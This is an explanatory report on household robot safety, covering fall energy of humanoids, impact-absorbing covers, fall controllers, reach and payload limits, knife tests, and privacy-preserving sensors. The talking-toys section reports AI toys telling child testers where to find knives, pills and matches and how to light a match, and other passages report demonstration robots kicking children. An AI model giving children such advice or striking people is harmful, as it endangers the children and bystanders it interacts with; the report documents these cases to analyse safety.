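
### Brooks's three-metre rule

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since 1992 and whose company now makes wheeled warehouse robots, advises people to stay at least 3 metres from any full-size walking robot. His argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* starts from how these robots balance. Human legs are springy and recycle energy from one step to the next, but current humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors. When the robot starts to tip, the motors add a lot of energy to correct it. If the correction works, the legs push against the ground and remove the extra energy over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the legs still have that energy but nothing to push against, so they swing fast and hit whatever is in the way.

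Futurism reports an accident of this kind in China earlier in 2026. A Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, lost its balance while performing for a crowd, hit the ground and thrashed its limbs, giving a man a bloody nose.

Brooks accepts that people feel quite safe beside half-size humanoids, and he has walked within centimetres of them himself, but he argues that this experience does not carry over to larger robots. Doubling every length multiplies the volume, and so the mass, by eight (2³). By his reasoning, the motors must then put in eight times as much energy to catch a stumble. The true figure could be higher, because the larger robot may need proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass. A leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold.

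Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass, m, by eight, so at the same speed, v, it has eight times the kinetic energy, ½mv². If it topples, it converts its potential energy, mgh, into motion, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. Because h also doubles, the fall releases sixteen times as much energy.

The three-metre figure is Brooks's rule of thumb, not a calculated distance. It leaves some margin, since a robot of NEO's height that falls flat covers about 1.7 metres of floor, plus the length of any outstretched arm. Keeping that distance also rules out most of what a home humanoid is for. Many kitchens are less than three metres across, and a robot can't help a person out of bed from three metres away.

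### How much energy a falling robot has

The table compares falls onto a level floor, assuming each robot's centre of mass is at half its height. The last column treats the robot as a uniform rigid rod pivoting at its feet, whose top hits the floor at a speed of √(3gH), where H is the robot's height. *Media Monitor* (2026) gives the size of the Unitree H2, and the robots in the last two rows are hypothetical.

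| Robot | Mass | Height | Energy of fall | Speed of head at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fauna Sprout | 22.7 kg | 107 cm | 119 J | 5.6 m/s |
| 1X NEO | 30 kg | 168 cm | 247 J | 7.0 m/s |
| Unitree H2 | 70 kg | 180 cm | 618 J | 7.3 m/s |
| 70 kg humanoid of NEO's height | 70 kg | 168 cm | 577 J | 7.0 m/s |
| Sprout enlarged to NEO's height | 88 kg | 168 cm | about 720 J | 7.0 m/s |

When it falls, NEO has about a third of the energy of the enlarged Sprout because it has about a third of the mass. The scaling law applies to enlarging a design without changing it, whereas 1X built a tall robot from much lighter parts. 1X deserves credit for showing that light construction can keep a robot's energy below what the scaling law predicts, even though NEO has twice the energy of the original Sprout.

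A lighter robot does not fall more slowly, however. NEO's head would reach the floor at about 7 m/s, as would the head of a 70 kg robot of the same height. That is more than three times the 2 m/s at which Haddadin and colleagues found that blows to a head that is free to move were unlikely to cause serious injury. The effective mass at the top of a falling rod is a third of its total mass, which would be 10 kg for NEO and 23 kg for the heavier robot. A person lying on the floor would also be clamped between it and the robot, which is when extra mass matters most. The robot would hit a standing adult earlier in its fall, when it is moving more slowly, but the adult might then fall too.

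A fall can also involve more energy than the table shows. The table's figure excludes any energy the motors add while the robot tries to recover, which was Brooks's main concern, and it assumes a level floor. If NEO fell down a flight of stairs 2.5 metres high, it would gain about 740 J more, three times the energy of the fall in the table.

### Softer landings and a robot that sits down

Covering a robot in material that absorbs impact can make its falls less harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, used a material that stays flexible in normal movement and stiffens within a millisecond when something hits it. A 12 mm layer cut the peak force from a 5 kg weight dropped from 1 metre by 87%. They then fitted covers to a 42 kg humanoid made by EngineAI, where some of the team work. The robot got up from more than 30 dynamic falls in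 a row with the covers on, whereas it had broken after one or two without them.

Most of these tests measured damage to the robot, but two measured the pressure on what it hit. When the team pushed the robot over, the covers reduced the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals, or about 42%. When its arm struck a punching bag, they reduced the peak from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals, or 59%. The covers should also help protect a person, although 8 megapascals is still 800 newtons on a square centimetre, and a test on a punching bag can't show whether the blow would break a rib. The covers spread out the force of a blow but don't make the robot lighter, so they would do little for a child trapped underneath it.

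Another approach is to train the robot to fall well. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a Unitree G1 a small neural network that detects falls the robot can no longer prevent. In simulation, it detected them about 0.4 seconds before impact. A second learned controller then takes over and limits the damage from the fall, for example by tucking in the robot's legs or bracing with its elbows.

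The team reports that in simulation, SafeFall cut peak contact force by 68%, from about 4,000 to 1,300 newtons, compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls, and by 59% compared with one that lets its joints go limp. On the real robot, the team instead measured peak impulse (force multiplied by time), which SafeFall reduced by 22% compared with limp joints.

SafeFall is trained to limit damage to the robot, and its training does not account for people nearby. Meng and colleagues penalised impacts to the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts to the torso, thighs and elbows, based on each part's replacement cost and importance. The controller receives readings of the robot's own tilt and joint positions but no camera images, so it cannot tell whether the robot is about to land on someone. It might even injure a person by swinging a sturdy elbow towards them to protect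 an expensive hand. The method also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs.

Agility designed its latest humanoid, Digit 5, to protect the people it works close to. The company unveiled the robot on 15 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Its sensors and AI software continuously check for people, and when they detect someone, the robot moves out of the way, stops or lowers itself into a seated position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

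Sitting down is mechanically sound. Halving the height of the centre of mass halves the energy of any later fall, and a robot resting on its knees and feet has a wider base. But the protection depends on detecting the person in time, so it comes from software and sensors rather than from the body. A video also shows only that the manoeuvre worked once, not how often the robot fails to detect someone. And Digit 5 is made for workplaces, where people come and go. In a small flat someone is nearly always close by, so a robot that sat down every time would be unable to finish its chores.

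### What the accident records show

Nobody has published a fall rate for humanoids in homes, where there are still very few of them. The nearest substitute is *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026), which compiled 126 events involving humanoids and people in industry. The most common type was a robot falling onto a person (18 events, or 14.3%). Another 15 were arm or torso strikes, and 10 were contact with a swinging leg. A wheeled robot has no legs to swing and is much less likely to topple, so wheels might have prevented many of the 28 falls and leg strikes, which make up 22% of the total. Wheels would have done little to prevent most of the others, such as dropped tools and fingers crushed during a handover.

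These percentages are shares of the events Wen collected, not probabilities. Wen took 48 events from research publications, 15 from industrial demonstration reports and 63 from online videos, selecting videos that clearly showed both the robot's movement and its distance from people. People are more likely to film and share a dramatic fall than a pinched finger, and the collection does not include how many hours the robots worked without incident. Two people labelled the events and agreed closely, but consistent labelling cannot correct a skewed sample. The study is more useful for understanding how falls develop. In a typical sequence, a foot slips, the torso jerks and the centre of mass shifts sideways, all within about 1.2 seconds. A healthy adult might jump clear in that time, but someone with a walking frame would not.

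A legged robot can also injure people without falling. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing martial-arts moves at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies it as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that there were no clear barriers between the robot and the children. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that the boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed but criticised the staff for responding slowly. Nobody has established why the robot kicked him. At a science museum in Hubei, a Unitree humanoid giving a martial-arts demonstration kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), another AI-generated summary, adds that the family and the museum's operator reached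 a settlement.

The G1 weighs about 32 kg, roughly as much as NEO, and Futurism reports that its joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque. A walking robot needs strong, fast legs to carry its weight and catch itself when it stumbles, so a maker cannot weaken them as freely as it can a gripper. Household humanoids don't need to do roundhouse kicks, but leaving kicks out of their software does not make their legs any weaker.

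## What a small or weak robot can still do with objects, tools and words

The harm from a robot's kick, fall or blow depends on its weight or strength, but many other household accidents need little of either. A kitchen knife weighs about 200 grams and a strip of tablets far less, so a robot too weak to hurt anyone with its bare hand can still pick up either and do harm with it. A maker can try to prevent this by limiting how high the robot reaches or how much it lifts. Both limits remove some hazards completely, but they also rule out chores that people want a robot to do.

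### Reach and the kitchen worktop

A robot vacuum cannot touch the stove, but a robot with an arm is harder to keep away from it. *BEHAVIOR Robot Suite* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines where objects are in 1,000 everyday activities, which an earlier benchmark simulates in virtual houses, offices and restaurants. The objects' heights cluster around 9, 49, 94 and 143 cm, roughly the heights of the floor, a seat, a worktop and a shelf.

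A robot that could not reach above 80 cm would be unable to touch the hob, the kettle or the knife block. It would also lose everything in the two upper clusters, so it could not clear plates, wipe the worktop or put a cup on a shelf. Hobs are at worktop height, so any height limit that keeps the robot away from the hob also keeps it away from the worktop.

The table compares four robots by this measure. *The Design of Stretch* (Kemp, Edsinger and colleagues, 2021) describes the first Stretch, the 23 kg predecessor of Stretch 4. The Galaxea R1 is the wheeled, two-armed robot that Jiang and colleagues used.

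| Robot | Highest reach | Reach outwards | Object heights it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum (typical) | About 10 cm, no arm | None | Floor only, by pushing | General product figures |
| First Stretch | 110 cm | 71 cm | Floor, seat, worktop | Kemp and colleagues |
| Weave Isaac 1 | 203 cm | 97 cm | All four | Yanko Design |
| Galaxea R1 | 200 cm | 206 cm | All four | Jiang and colleagues |

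Kemp and colleagues gave the first Stretch enough reach to work on a standard 92 cm worktop. An optional wrist raises that reach to about 130 cm, so this physical limit, too, depends on which parts are fitted.

When idle, Isaac 1 folds down to about 3 feet (90 cm), roughly worktop height. On command, it extends and can reach a height of 80 inches (203 cm), which is higher than many people keep their medicines.

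According to The Next Web, Weave's Isaac 1 picks up, folds and puts away clothes, makes the bed and tidies up shoes and toys, but does not load or run the washing machine. None of these chores involves a stove or a knife. But the software and Weave's business plan determine the chores, so Weave could add others without changing the robot's hardware. A remote operator, who can already take over for difficult tasks, can use the robot's full 203 cm.

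### How much strength chores need

For a light robot on wheels, the limit on payload may come from its balance and not from its motors. Kemp and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the robot is like a see-saw. The pivot is the wheel it would tip over, with the robot's own weight on one side and the load on the other. It starts to tip when the two sides balance:

m_payload = m_robot · d / r

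Here d is the horizontal distance from the pivot to the robot's centre of mass, and r is the distance from the pivot to the load. Doubling the reach halves the payload, and only a heavier robot or a wider base can restore it. A version of the model adapted to the first Stretch's three wheels predicted that the robot would tip at full reach under a 3.47 kg load. The team pulled down on the gripper with a force gauge and measured 3.46 kg.

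Stretch 4 has the same trade-off. Hello Robot lists its weight as 46 kg, or 33 kg with the ballast removed for transport, so 13 kg of it is there to keep it from tipping. A designer who wants a useful arm on a narrow base has to add mass, which makes the robot more dangerous if it topples.

Tipping also limits how hard the robot can push sideways. In Kemp and colleagues' model, the first Stretch starts to tip at about 22 newtons when its arm is 1.1 metres above the floor. That is about a third of the 65 N pain limit for the face, and software cannot raise it. This protects a seated or standing adult well, but the protection is weaker lower down, because the tipping force rises as the arm descends and passes 65 N at about 36 cm, where a baby's face might be. The motors are too strong to provide this protection themselves. With the software force limits switched off, the robot pulled with more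 than 70 N and lifted more than 6 kg, nearly twice the load that tips it at full reach.

Many useful tasks need little strength. Drawing on earlier studies, Kemp and colleagues report that many drawers and cabinet doors open with a pull of under 20 N, and that wiping or shaving a face takes a push of under 10 N. The objects that people with disabilities most want a robot to fetch weigh less than 1.2 kg. A weak robot could therefore help someone a lot if they cannot reach a dropped phone.

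*Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (2019), a review of a competition for household robots, goes further and suggests that a robot should be able to carry a 20-litre water bottle, hold a big dog on a leash and open a jar of mayonnaise. Twenty litres of water weigh 20 kg, so a robot that can carry that much is not weak.

A robot that cannot lift more than 1.2 kg could not pick up a full kettle or a cast-iron pan, which makes it safer. But it could still lift almost anything else that is dangerous in a kitchen or bathroom.

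### Objects that do the damage themselves

A weak robot can badly scald a toddler by tipping over a mug of fresh tea, which weighs well under a kilogram, because the heat comes from the kettle. It can do harm with even less physical action by bringing an elderly woman the wrong tablets, which she then swallows herself. A force sensor could not detect that mistake.

Cleaning products are harder still, because each may be fairly safe until it is mixed with another. Bleach gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acidic descaler, and a few hundred millilitres of each are enough to make a small bathroom dangerous. Jiang and colleagues trained their robot to clean a toilet with a sponge, open and close the lid, and press the flush. An owner would naturally want the next version to use a cleaning product as well. The safety of that depends on what is already in the bowl, which may be colourless.

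A robot can cause harm by where it leaves an object, even if it is gone when the harm happens. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a hypothetical humanoid in a kindergarten that puts a can on a table 2 cm from the edge. A child runs past and bumps the table, and the can falls. The paper proposes that the robot must leave objects at least 10 cm from any edge, a rule that a light, padded robot needs as much as a heavy one does.

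In all these cases the robot only carries something. The first premise of the body argument, that a harm requires a certain physical ability, is still true, but any robot that can fetch a drink has the ability needed here. A maker can still use the body as a limit by removing that ability altogether, as in a robot vacuum, but the robot then can't fetch anything.

### Sharp tools in a light arm

The same research group tested the same kind of arm with and without knives, which allows a more precise comparison. In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) used the 14 kg lightweight arm that had produced such low injury scores in the crash tests. They fitted it with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver, each glued into a rigid mounting so that looseness would not soften the contact.

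In one test, a robot drove a kitchen knife into a block of silicone at 0.25 m/s, aiming for a point 8 cm deep. With no collision response, the blade went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 N. At the same speed, a bare robot hand with an effective mass of 2 kg would stay within the pain limit for the forehead.

The team then used a leg of pork. With the robot's safety system off, some of the stab wounds would have been serious enough to kill a person, according to *Researchers study knife-wielding robots* (2010), a news report on the experiments. When the researchers turned on the system, which detects collisions through sensors in the robot arm's joints, the cuts were shallower, and sometimes the tool did not cut at all. Haddadin trusted the system enough to try it on his own arm.

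A blunt blow is over too quickly for stopping on contact to help much, but a blade takes longer to do its damage. At 0.25 m/s, it takes about 140 milliseconds to go 35 mm deep, which gives the robot time to detect the resistance and stop or pull back. A light arm gives little protection when it holds a knife, so safety depends mostly on the software. The researchers still had reservations about ever letting home robots use knives.

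A robot can break a person's skin without holding a knife. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, point out that the force data in the 2025 industrial standard come from blunt impacts and do not cover edges or points. To fill part of that gap, they ran 1,080 tests in which a weighted pendulum hit pigs' front feet, which stood in for human hands. The pendulum carried a metal wedge, an unsharpened right-angled edge or a sheet 1.6 mm thick, like the rim of a baking tray. It struck at an angle and slid along the skin, and the foot was free to swing away.

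They found no cuts or grazes below 0.78 joules for the edge, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge. If a robot's hand and the object in it have an effective mass of 2 kg, they reach 0.78 joules at about 0.9 m/s. According to Kirschner and colleagues, the energy allowed for a sliding contact is more than twice that for a head-on one, so the safe speed for a head-on blow from the same edge would be about 0.6 m/s or less, a small fraction of NEO's listed hand speed.

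Even these figures may be too high. Some cuts occurred at the lowest energies the team tried, so the team calls for gentler tests to find the true threshold for edges. Pig skin is also tough, and none of the test pieces was as sharp as a kitchen knife. A robot that unloads a dishwasher will handle knives every day, and the padding on its forearm will not cover their blades.

### Robot mowers, where the tool is part of the body

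A robot mower always carries its blades, and its makers rely mainly on its shape to guard them. The blades sit under a shell, set back from the edge. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen et al., 2021) tested how well this protects hedgehogs, which feed on lawns at night, by running 18 models of mower against dead ones. No machine detected an animal without touching it, and none detected young hedgehogs under 200 grams. Some models caused severe damage, while others consistently caused none.

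Three features reduced the injuries. Pivoting blades swing back when they hit something solid, and a skid plate, a disc beneath the blades, keeps them off whatever the mower rides over. The third feature was front-wheel drive.

These results are among the better evidence for the body argument. The mowers with harmless designs did less damage on contact because of their bodies, not because they were better at recognising a hedgehog. The failures show that protection depends on the size of the gap under the shell, and a guard that stops an adult hedgehog may let a young one through. The tests used dead hedgehogs, which cannot move away, so they measured what happens in a collision and not how often collisions happen.

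Guarding the tool, as on a mower, is difficult to copy indoors. A mower has one tool, which never leaves its housing, so an engineer can design a guard around it, but a general-purpose gripper picks up whatever the chore requires. A maker could supply the robot with its own blunt-ended knife or guarded peeler and tell owners to lock away the rest, but the protection would then depend on owners doing so.

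### The lamp, the cord and the pitcher

A robot can also cause damage with an object it never touches. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot plans a path that keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher and follows it exactly, but the cord tightens and drags the pitcher off the table.

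Tsai and colleagues use the example to separate three possible mistakes. The robot may not notice that the cord and the pitcher are connected. It may notice, but not predict that moving the lamp will pull the pitcher. Or it may predict this and still fail to limit its own movement. If the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, they want it to look from another angle or ask the user before it moves anything. They also propose a test that changes only the route of the cord and keeps the request and the positions of both objects the same. If the robot behaves the same way in both versions, it has not understood the danger.

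This is a position paper, and nobody has run the lamp test, but the mechanics are easy to check. Sliding a full 2 kg pitcher across a smooth table takes roughly 5 N, depending on the surface, while many drawers need up to 20 N to open. A robot too weak to move the pitcher would struggle to open a drawer, so limiting strength doesn't solve the problem here for a robot that does household work.

Cords can also let a robot move objects it cannot reach. A robot vacuum cannot reach an iron on a worktop, but it can catch a cord that hangs to the floor and may pull the iron down. The earlier conclusion that a vacuum cannot pull a pan off the hob holds only because pans do not have cords.

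### Stopping with something in its hand

A robot that stops without falling over may still be dangerous because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, it may be holding something. If a caregiver presses the emergency stop while a wheeled robot is passing a bowl of soup over someone's lap, the robot freezes with the soup still there. The same problem arises if the robot switches to another task or refuses to continue the first. They argue that the robot's duty continues until the load is somewhere safe, so a robot that receives a new request while carrying a hot drink should put the drink down first.

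A robot carrying liquid can also spill it by stopping too sharply. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with a fixed arm carrying water. When the controller did not account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When it did, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A robot has the extra 0.14 seconds for the gentler stop only if it starts braking earlier. If a child runs out in front of it, it may have to either bump into the child or throw hot water towards them.

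A maker can reduce this hazard through design, for instance with a lidded cup or a tray that stays level. A lid on a drink protects against a sudden stop, a stumble or a bad decision by the model, but this doesn't work for a pan of frying onions.

Even a small or weak robot can spread a hazard that isn't visible. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up wet paint with a dark cloth, gets interrupted while rinsing it, and later uses the same cloth on a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may list it as cleaned. If the cloth held bleach instead of paint, and the robot used it on a surface that someone had just descaled, the result would be toxic gas rather than a stain. Whether the robot remembers where the cloth has been depends on its software and on how well developers train it against such hazards, not on its size or strength.

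### Talking toys

A robot can do harm without moving, by giving dangerous advice. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys that use AI language models to talk with children in its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, told testers where in a home to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and explained how to light a match. Miko 3, a small robot, told a user whose age the testers had set to five where to find matches and plastic bags.

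FoloToy took its Kumma bear off sale and announced a safety audit. OpenAI, whose model the bear had been using, suspended the company's access. The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. In December, NBC News tested another maker's talking toy, Miiloo, and obtained instructions for lighting a match and sharpening a knife.

The testers were adults looking for failures, and some of the worst answers came only after long conversations, so the results do not show how often a child would hear such things. They do show that a soft, light and weak body does not prevent dangerous answers, since a teddy bear is about as soft, light and weak as a machine can be. A child can act on such an answer, for example by climbing on a chair to reach the matches. Only the model's training, or a filter on what it says, can prevent the answer itself.

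Home robots that talk have the same weakness, and their users may rely on them more. If a robot like the Stretch 4 that gives reminders to a man with dementia told him to take tablets he had already taken, its arm's payload limit would not protect him.

### Controlling the house without touching it

A robot can also act through other machines. In November 2026 1X's chief designer, Dar Sleeper, shared a video of a NEO head with no body. When someone asks it to pick a film, the television comes on, the head works through the Apple TV menus, and *The Lord of the Rings* starts playing. The head was a factory reject, and Koetsier writes that 1X staff already use such heads to connect up their whole homes. 1X has so far only teased the idea.

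Choosing the wrong film does no harm, but if an owner connected the front door, the oven or an electric heater in the same way, a misheard request could unlock the door at night or turn on a heater with washing draped over it. An intruder who took over the head could do either deliberately. Every feature that 1X cites for NEO's physical safety is irrelevant to these harms, because the head has no arms, legs or payload. According to Koetsier, it has cameras, microphones, speakers, an internet connection and an AI model.

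The owner can limit the damage by choosing which devices to connect, and the smart-home system can block certain commands. These are software limits that can be changed with a few taps on a phone. A firmer limit has to be built into the device itself. A message can't unlock an ordinary mechanical lock, and an oven can have a switch that someone must press before it accepts a remote command to heat. The switch protects against a robot that is only a head, but a robot with an arm and enough reach could press it.

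## Limiting what a robot can sense

The NEO head that 1X staff use at home has no arms, but its cameras and microphones can still record the people who live there. A maker can limit this through the form factor too, by leaving out a sensor or fitting one that records less. The robot then collects less data that could leak, but it also misses hazards it would otherwise have detected. A care robot without a camera, for example, can't film a woman in her bathroom or see that she has fallen there.

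A weaker gripper motor limits the chores a robot can do but usually doesn't make it more dangerous, whereas poorer sensors may make it bump into people more often. Every limit on sensing therefore needs an assessment of both what the robot can reveal and what it can no longer detect.

### Hardware as a ceiling on safety

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, argue that a robot's hardware limits what its safety software can do. However capable its model, a robot cannot reason about a hazard that its sensors don't detect. Their example is a robot with no sense of smell, which cannot tell that milk has gone off before serving it. They want developers to consider sensors for touch, sound, smell and taste as well as cameras.

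A robot could partly solve the milk problem by reading the date on the carton, but it would need a camera sharp enough for small print, and milk left out overnight can spoil before its date. The argument also concerns only what a robot is able to do. A robot with an electronic nose could still serve spoiled milk if nobody had trained its model to act on the reading.

Sinha and colleagues also ask whether some protections could move from software into hardware, because a malicious prompt or an intruder can bypass the safe behavior a model has learned. They suggest sensors that expose less sensitive information, hardware that authenticates sensor data or marks it so that faked data stands out, and mechanisms that detect tampering before it affects the model. They pose this as an open question and test none of these ideas. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of embodied AI safety, Feng, Zhang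 and colleagues (2026) also call for hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands, in addition to training the model. Of these proposals, only the sensors that expose less sensitive information reduce what the robot can detect.

### Two privacy failures in robot vacuums

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed a woman on the toilet and a young child. The images went to Scale AI, which pays workers around the world to label AI training data. Workers in Venezuela then reportedly shared them in private groups on Facebook and Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022), which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review.

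iRobot was collecting recordings on purpose, and the leak happened after the recordings left the robots, so nobody had to break into the machines. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that the company confirmed the images came from its test machines and said the users had signed agreements to send it their recordings. Mozilla doubts that these users knew other people could watch them. In a post quoted in Scary Mommy's *Big Brother*, Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, defended the practice, saying that such data makes it possible to build features like object recognition and avoidance.

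The failure in 2026 had a different cause. In February, The Verge reported that a man who wanted to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller had gained access to about 7,000 of the machines in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and see floor plans of the homes. DJI's servers had not properly checked which robots he was entitled to use. The company fixed the fault with two updates in February and said it had found the problem itself in late January.

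Better software and stricter contracts might have prevented both failures. A robot without a camera would have had no pictures to leak in either case, though the man could still have obtained sound and floor plans.

### Leaving out the camera

Roombas navigated with infrared sensors for many years, and only some newer models have cameras, according to HotHardware's *It Sucks When Your Robot Vac Records You On The Toilet*. A vacuum without a camera takes no pictures, but it still detects obstacles and distances and may store a map, which the maker can keep on the robot or send to a server. Navigation sensors can reveal more about a household than their purpose suggests.

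A vacuum without a camera is much less likely to recognise an object before touching it. It may run into an iron's hanging cord, which one with a camera might recognise and avoid. That may be acceptable for a machine that only cleans floors, but a robot with an arm has to find a cup before it can pick it up. Leaving out the camera also rules out using a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

### Recording depth or very few pixels

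A depth camera measures how far away each point is and records no colour, so it captures the shape of a letter on the table but not the writing on it. Another option is a colour camera with very few pixels. If a camera with 16 × 16 pixels has a 60-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 7 cm at a distance of 1 metre. A face then takes up only a few pixels, and a pill on the floor is almost invisible.

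*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (Huang, Daniel and colleagues, University of Bonn, 2026) compares four combinations of depth and colour to measure what these sensors reveal and what they lose. The table shows the share of each class's pixels that software labelled correctly, averaged over 20 classes of object and surface. The tests used one collection of indoor scenes similar to the software's training data and another that was new to it. The last column shows how many pieces of text a text reader recovered exactly, out of 384 on credit cards, passports and private chats.

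| What the robot records | Recognition, familiar collection | Recognition, new collection | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed colour and depth | 80.3% | 64.5% | 331 of 384 |
| Detailed depth only | 77.3% | 49.9% | 0 of 384 |
| Colour at 16 × 12 pixels only | 52.2% | 26.3% | 0 of 384 |
| Detailed depth and colour at 16 × 12 pixels | 82.1% | 56.5% | 0 of 384 |

Adding a tiny colour image to detailed depth recovers much of the lost recognition without making any text readable. The rows use different recognition software, so the result in the familiar collection does not show that a worse camera is better. In the new collection, detailed colour is still 8 percentage points ahead. The 20 classes are mostly furniture and parts of the room, such as beds, doors and sinks, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the robot would notice a knife.

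The zeros in the last column are good for privacy but bad for semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things are. A robot that cannot read a passport cannot read a medicine label, an allergy warning or the date on a milk carton either. Huang, Pan and Bennewitz (2026) explain in *Depth-Only Open-Vocabulary 3D Semantic Segmentation For Privacy-Preserving Robotic Applications* that software working from depth alone also has trouble telling apart objects of similar shape, because it lacks colour and texture. In a kitchen, those objects could be a bottle of descaler and a bottle of squash.

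Robots can find large objects using images with very little detail. In Huang, Pan and colleagues' *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (2025), a wheeled robot searching for a sofa, chair, table or painting succeeded in 34 of 40 trials with 16 × 16 pixel images, compared with 37 of 40 at full resolution. The team also used an AI model to check 130 images of faces, bank cards, passports and chats for private information. At 16 × 16 pixels, the model classified none of the images as containing readable private information, but it classified about half as containing private information, readable or not. The outline of a bank card, for example, was enough to identify it as one.

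None of these sensors stops the robot from sending what it does record. Depth images still show a person's outline and posture, and many people would find even that too intrusive at home.

### Scrambling the scene before it becomes data

A more radical option is a camera that never forms a picture. Taras, Suenderhauf and colleagues (2023), in *The Need for Inherently Privacy-Preserving Vision in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, propose moving as much processing as possible into the optics and analogue electronics, where a remote intruder cannot reach it. They designed such a camera to help a robot work out where it is:

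1. An array of tiny mirrors directs light from successive points along a random line or circle in the scene onto a single light sensor.
2. An analogue circuit keeps only the brightest and darkest values along that line or circle.
3. The camera repeats this about 1,000 times and collects the pairs of values, without recording where in the scene they came from.
4. Only this collection, a kind of fingerprint of the scene, becomes digital data. The robot looks for the closest match among fingerprints from places it has already visited.

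In a simulation with photographs of an office floor, this method located the camera about as accurately as a standard method that uses full images. Many different scenes produce the same fingerprint, so an intruder who constructed a matching picture could not know whether it showed the real scene. According to the University of Sydney's *New privacy-preserving robotic cameras obscure images beyond human recognition* (2024), the researchers tried to reconstruct recognisable images and failed, then invited others to try. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that reconstruction is impossible. The researchers had not yet built a physical prototype at that point.

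The robot can send the fingerprint but not a picture, because no picture exists. However, the camera does only one job. A robot can use it to work out that it is in the hallway, but not that a toddler is sitting there. Taras and colleagues accept this limitation and advise designers to build each camera for a particular task. A robot vacuum could combine such a camera with bump sensors, but a laundry robot would need another camera to find the laundry.

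The owner also cannot recover information that the optics destroy, even to find out how an accident happened. Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* that fixed optics cannot both guarantee privacy and allow the picture to be recovered. If the optics preserve enough information to rebuild the picture, anyone who knows the optics can in principle rebuild it.

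Their prototype instead changes its optics at random for every frame and keeps the settings secret, like a key. With the key, they could rebuild faces well enough for recognition software to score 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the key, a face detector found a face in almost none of the images. In the few cases where an attempt to rebuild the picture did produce a detectable face, the recognition score was 0.67, which is still better than guessing, so the images can reveal some information about identity.

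### Shutters and processing on the robot

A physical shutter over the lens stops the camera from capturing anything, but only while it is closed. Owners of Weave's Isaac 1 have a similar option, since they can physically disable its cameras. While the shutter is closed, the robot can't do any task that needs sight, and if it has an arm, it should keep the arm still. The shutter also doesn't stop the microphone from recording.

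Processing images on the robot avoids this loss of sight, because the robot captures the full picture but sends only part of it, or none. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes software that hides sensitive objects in video, with average success ratios of 0.97 across videos of different lengths and 0.94 across privacy rules of different complexity. If a robot films all day, even a small failure rate can lead to many failures.

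A robot can also keep all its pictures and send out only simplified data, such as a map. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) tested this in 120 simulated indoor scenes. Three formats of navigation data guided the robot equally well, but software could match the data to the right scene between 53% and 97% of the time, depending on the format. The software was matching altered copies of the same data, so fresh recordings of a real home might be harder to match. When the robot had to find an object, sending a target area instead of the object's name cut the software's score for guessing the type of object from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

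Keeping every picture at home would put at risk the tasks that need more computing power than the robot has. *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that may have to use a remote service to work out its position reliably. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the large models behind general-purpose robots do not fit on the robot and run in the cloud. The restriction would also prevent remote help, because an operator who takes over NEO or Isaac 1 has to see what is in front of the robot.

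### Which sensor limits are body limits

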